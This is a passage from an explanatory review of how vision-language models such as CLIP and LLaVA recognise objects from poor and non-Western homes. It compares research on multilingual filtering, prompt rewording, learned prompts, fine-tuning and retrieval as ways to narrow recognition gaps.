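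A filter can also judge captions more fairly after translation. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, translated the captions of 128 million web pairs into English. They then selected the best pairs with a filter similar to CLIP and trained small CLIP models for equally long on each selection:

| Selected data | Pairs kept | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
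|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| All languages, original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| All languages, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| All languages, translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Original and translated selections combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The benefit of translating captions before filtering comes from the different images that pass the filter, since translating after filtering made the model worse. Only about two-thirds of the selected images were the same whether the filter scored original or translated captions. With translation first, most of the selected pairs originally had non-English captions. Accuracy rose in every GeoDE region, and rose most in Africa.

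Here English-only data did worst even on ImageNet, the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues found. The difference is likely due to the size of the collections. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million good English pairs, so their model saw each one about eight times, and new pairs in any language probably helped more than further repetition. Pouget and colleagues drew on a collection of billions, which had plenty of English pairs.

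The disagreement is partly about what ImageNet measures. Its pictures are mostly Western, so part of a 2-point loss on ImageNet is a trade-off for better recognition in other regions, though a developer might treat the loss as a sign of a weaker model. The loss still matters for users in North America and Europe, whose household objects the globally trained models also recognised less well.

On this evidence, English-only filtering is hard to justify for a model used worldwide. Mixing the data avoids most of the ImageNet loss, and the benefit for landmarks is large. The case against all quality filters is weaker, because some improve recognition of household objects. Before adopting a filter, a developer should compare models trained with and without it, for as long as the planned training run if affordable, and publish the accuracy for each income group.

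Keeping global data does much less to reduce the income gap. In the best controlled result, the gap shrank by about a sixth, and neither using ten times as much data nor giving rare languages extra weight reliably improved on that. None of these teams tested the most direct remedy, which is to deliberately add pictures of poor homes to the training data.

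## Correcting a model that is already trained

Most users of an image-text model can't change its training data, but they can reword the text they give it, train it briefly on extra pictures, swap it for another model or supply reference material with each question. Rewording takes the least effort, because a contrastive model can compare a picture with any sentence the user writes.

### Rewording the search

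Suppose a search for "a photo of cutlery" misses the cutlery in poor Cameroonian homes. The user could translate the prompt into French, add "from Cameroon" or add "from a poor country". Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, tried all three methods on Dollar Street. Their main model joins SigLIP's image encoder to a text encoder that handles 201 languages. As in their 2023 study, they ranked all the pictures together and measured recall.

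In 35 of 39 countries, prompts translated into a main local language retrieved fewer pictures from the two poorest quartiles than English prompts did. The exceptions were French for Burkina Faso, Hausa for Nigeria, Urdu for Pakistan and Swahili for Tanzania, where recall rose by at most 1.5 points. Averaged over 40 languages, recall fell by 2.2 points for the poor quartile and 7.5 for the rich one, so the gap narrowed although neither group benefited.

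Poor translation may explain some of the loss. Recall for the poor quartile fell by only 0.7 points in French but by 7.7 in Ewe, a West African language that the translation software handles much less well. In 24 countries, at least one other language did better than English, but it was rarely the local one. With 28 languages to choose from, one may beat English by chance.

Adding the country's own name worked much better, raising recall for lower-income homes in 38 of 42 countries. Average recall for these homes rose from 30.3% to 41.6% with the main model, and from 25.4% to 45.0% with CLIP ViT-B/32.

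A search that names one country also affects pictures from everywhere else. The table shows how each addition changed the main model's recall across the whole dataset, in percentage points:

| Words added to the prompt | Poor | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recall with the English prompt) | 22.4% | 35.9% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Name of a low-income country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
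| Name of a lower-middle-income country | +4.2 | −4.3 | −15.3 | −16.9 |
| Name of an upper-middle-income country | +2.4 | −3.7 | −12.9 | −14.7 |
| Name of a high-income country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| "A poor country" or similar | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| "A rich country" or similar | +2.9 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −6.6 |
| "A country", "a home" or similar | +1.5 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −5.2 |

The poor quartile was the only one whose recall ever rose. Naming a lower-middle-income country closed a 21-point gap between the poor and rich quartiles, bringing their recall to 26.6% and 26.7%, but mostly because recall fell for the rich quartile. Average recall over the four quartiles dropped from about 37% to 29%, so the search also returned more wrong pictures.

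Nwatu and colleagues argue that the extra words shift the model away from the rich-world version of an object it learned as standard. Their searches with added words found pit latrines and leaves used as toilet paper, which the plain English prompts had missed. However, the model's knowledge of a country can't explain all of the effect. Adding "from Canada" raised recall for the poor quartile by 4.2 points, while "from India" raised it by 1.5 and "from Pakistan" lowered it by 2.7.

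The large gains for a country's own homes may also have little to do with recognising objects. In a pooled ranking, the words "from Cameroon" probably raise the scores of all pictures that look Cameroonian, whatever they show.

Classification avoids this problem if every label names the same country. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with CLIP ViT-B/32. Adding the country's name to every label raised accuracy on African pictures from 43.7% to 45.2%, far less than the 20-point rise in recall with the same encoder, although the two tests covered different sets of homes.

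Adding a country or income level takes almost no effort and needs no training. It suits someone looking specifically for pictures of poor homes, for example to build a more balanced dataset. In a general search tool, the worse results for other homes probably outweigh the benefit.

### Describing how objects look in each country

A country's name helps only if the model has learned how things look there. Buettner and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3, a language model, for descriptions. They showed it one worked example, a Japanese bathtub that is "short in length and deep", then asked for the features of each object in each country. They turned every feature into a sentence, such as "a photo of a roof in Myanmar which has thatch". For picture $I$, topic $c$ and country $g$, the score is the average over the set of sentences $D_g(c)$:

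$$s(c,I,g)=\frac{1}{|D_g(c)|}\sum_{d\in D_g(c)}\phi(I,d)$$

where $\phi(I,d)$ is CLIP's score for the picture with sentence $d$. Because of the averaging, a roof doesn't have to match every description.

The table shows top-1 accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 on 95 Dollar Street topics, with each topic counting equally:

| Text for each label | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic name only | 64.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% |
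| Topic and country | 63.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| Topic and general descriptions | 64.2% | 48.8% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Topic, country and descriptions for that country | 65.5% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 59.7% |

The fullest version reduced the gap between Europe and Africa from 17.4 points to 14.7. General descriptions, which mention no country, produced about half the gain in Africa and all of it in Asia, so some of the benefit comes from just describing the object. On ViT-B/32, the fullest version helped Europe as much as Africa, so the gap stayed at about 15 points.

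The method needs about 6,000 requests to a language model for 95 topics in 63 countries. Compared with general descriptions, country-specific ones raised accuracy in 48 countries but lowered it in 15. Buettner and colleagues suggest that CLIP processes some detailed descriptions incorrectly and that GPT-3 may contain too little information about some places.

They also tried learning the prompt. Instead of the words "a photo of a", the text encoder receives four lists of numbers, which training adjusts while CLIP itself stays frozen. They used only 16 European pictures per topic. Training like this could fit the prompts too closely to European objects, so they added a penalty to the usual classification loss $L_{ce}$:

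$$L=L_{ce}+\lambda\left(1-\frac1N\sum_{c=1}^{N}\cos(w_c,k_c)\right)$$

Here $w_c$ is the text embedding for topic $c$ with the learned prompt, and $k_c$ is the average embedding of that topic's descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe. The penalty grows with the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

On African pictures, accuracy rose from 46.9% with the ordinary prompt to 57.2% with the full procedure. Learned prompts without the penalty reached 53.9%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from ordinary prompt training. The procedure needs one graphics card and about 1,500 labelled pictures. It did better than ordinary prompt training on 12 pictures per topic from Africa, Asia and the Americas, so it is attractive when local pictures are hard to get.

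### Objections to naming a country

Adding a country to the prompt requires knowing where the picture was taken. The user's location is a poor substitute, since a student in Berlin may be sorting photographs of her family's home in Lagos. Software can guess the country, but it does badly on indoor pictures. Guessing a household's income is harder to justify because of the risk of discrimination. The learned prompts avoid both problems by using the same 49-country average for every picture.

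The descriptions may also contain stereotypes. GPT-3's descriptions of homes mentioned mud for 16 of 18 African countries and none of 15 European ones. They mentioned balconies for 14 of the European countries and two of the African ones. A flat with a balcony in Nairobi could be a poor match for such a description of a Kenyan home.

Yet homes were among the topics that improved most with the learned prompts, by at least 14 points over ordinary prompt training. Descriptions that repeat the stereotype may score well on Dollar Street because more than half of its African pictures come from low-income homes. An auditor should therefore test the descriptions on city flats and wealthy homes in the same countries, and ask residents to correct them.

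Another objection is that the rich Western version remains the default. The word "refrigerator" still matches an electric appliance best, and anyone looking for a clay cooler must add a country or an income level. The plain English prompts clearly weren't neutral, since even adding "a home" lowered recall for the richer quartiles, though one could argue that most people who search for refrigerators want the appliance, in Malawi as well as in Canada. Labelling objects by function, as Nwatu and colleagues proposed in 2025, would change the default for everyone but would also lower CLIP's overall recall.

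### Fine-tuning on more varied pictures

Fine-tuning is training a finished model a little further on new examples. It requires access to the model's weights or to a service that trains the model for the user. When Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced GeoDE in 2023, they reported that adding just 1,000 to 2,000 of its pictures per region to a training set improved performance. MLCommons reports much larger gains from training classifiers on part of Dollar Street.

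Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, applied the idea to chat models. They had GPT-4o pick out foods, landmarks, festivals and other cultural items from Wikipedia articles about 188 countries. They then collected five pictures of each item from Google Images, and GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The resulting dataset, CultureVerse, has almost 197,000 training questions. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for two of the models:

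| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, before | 55.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, after | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, before | 74.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, after | 92.0% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 91.3% |

The gaps between continents almost disappeared, but the test was unusually easy for the fine-tuned models because every item also appeared in the training data, with different photographs. A model that had trained on four pictures of Pha That Luang, a Buddhist monument in Laos, only had to recognise it in a fifth. GPT-4o also wrote the questions for both the training and test sets, so the models could learn its way of phrasing them.

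Some of the gain evidently didn't come from learning about particular items. Training on only 5% of the data worked almost as well as training on all of it. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA recognised 51% of items across all continents. When Liu and colleagues trained it on European items alone, it recognised 77.6% of African items, compared with 85.8% after training on African items. Practice with the question format may account for much of the rise from the original 51%.

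CVQA, which other researchers wrote, is a better guide to what the model learned. LLaVA's accuracy on it rose by 7 points on average, with gains for most countries. This is useful but far smaller than the gain of 30 to 40 points on CultureVerse. Fine-tuning did little damage to general skills. LLaVA's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Training took one pass through the data on four high-end A100 graphics cards. For the income gap, the choice of pictures is a bigger limitation than computing power. CultureVerse covers famous dishes and monuments from Wikipedia but few everyday objects from poor homes, and it records no incomes. Someone who wants a model to recognise charcoal stoves should fine-tune it on pictures of charcoal stoves and test it on pictures from homes that are not in the training set.

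### Reducing reliance on texture

CLIP's mistakes on low-income homes often involved objects with unusual textures, so a model that relies more on shape might do better. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to reduce texture bias. The method repaints training pictures in the styles of different paintings, so an object's texture no longer indicates its label.

Top-5 accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0% overall, and from 25.2% to 29.3% for low-income pictures that annotators had marked for texture. For pictures with the same mark, it also rose by 3.0 points in Africa and 0.6 points in Asia.

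The 4.1-point gain for low-income pictures is weak evidence because the group is small. Annotators marked about one low-income picture in ten for texture, or at most about 390 pictures, so the gain amounts to 16 pictures or fewer. It would add only about 0.4 points to accuracy across all low-income homes. Gustafson and colleagues also compared just one pair of models. The method requires training from scratch, so a user who can't do that has to find a ready-made model.

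### Looking up reference material

A chat model that recognises a dish but lacks facts about it could look them up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program compares the picture and question with a collection of articles, then gives the model the best matches along with the question. This needs no training, but each answer takes longer and someone has to maintain the collection.

*RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 chat models on pictures from eight countries, including Nigeria, India and Mexico, and gave them retrieved Wikipedia articles as context. On average, retrieval improved answers to questions by 6% and captions by 11%. The benefit varied widely between countries, and small models tended to gain more.

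Caption scores can be misleading here. Li and colleagues proposed a measure that checks only whether a caption names the right country or nationality. It agreed with human judgements better than standard measures did, but a model could score well on it by copying a country's name from the article without describing the picture any better.

The search program can also have a recognition gap. When the team used CLIP to rank the articles, its first choice was relevant for 61% of pictures, rising to 72% after they fine-tuned CLIP on people's judgements of relevance. If CLIP mistakes an unfamiliar object for something else, the chat model may receive an article about the wrong thing, so retrieval could help least with pictures of unfamiliar objects, where it is most needed.

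Larger models may not benefit from retrieval at all. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on CVQA and on questions about food, giving each model five passages from Wikipedia. Searching with the picture and question together helped small models, but the largest did as well or better without retrieval. Models that reason before answering kept the benefit at larger sizes. Searching with a written caption of the picture gave worse results than no retrieval.

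These results may even overstate how much retrieval helps. Anugraha and colleagues built their collection partly by searching Wikipedia for the correct answers, so it was likely to contain what the models needed. A real collection may have no article on a village's local dish. Accuracy also dropped considerably when the instructions or reference passages weren't in English. Anyone who adds retrieval should compare results with and without it for each country and language, and turn it off where it makes them worse.

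### What a claim of success must show

A developer who claims to have reduced bias should publish each group's score before and after the change. The worst-off group's score should rise to a useful level, and the best-off group's shouldn't fall. The test should include countries and topics that were left out of training, because a model can do well on CultureVerse by recognising items from its training data. The developer should also repeat the training several times and report how much the results vary.

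The learned prompts of Buettner and colleagues meet some of these requirements. The table compares them with ordinary prompt training, using Dollar Street pictures from outside Europe:

| Requirement | Result for the learned prompts |
|---|---|
| Scores for each group | Low income: 44.3% to 46.8%; medium: 61.6% to 64.0%; high: 71.1% to 73.3% |
| A useful score for the worst-off group | Not met: accuracy for low-income homes is still below 50% |
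| No loss for the best-off group | Met: accuracy for high-income homes rose by 2.2 points |
| Unseen countries | Partly met: all training pictures were European, but the descriptions covered the test countries |
| Unseen topics | Not tested: training and test pictures covered the same 95 topics |
| Repeated runs | Partly met: the scores are averages of three runs, with no measure of how much the runs differed |

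A further experiment strengthens the evidence on unseen countries. When the team used descriptions for only the 14 European countries, accuracy on African pictures was 55.8%, lower than the 57.2% with descriptions for the test countries but still above the 53.9% from ordinary prompt training.

How much the income gap shrank depends on the comparison. The gap between high- and low-income homes was 26.5 points, barely below the 26.8 points with ordinary prompt training. It was 2.7 points smaller than with KgCoOp, an earlier method that keeps learned prompts close to CLIP's usual ones, partly because KgCoOp did worse on low-income homes than ordinary training did. The learned prompts helped all three income groups by similar amounts, so the study supports the claim that they improve recognition, but not that they greatly narrow the income gap.
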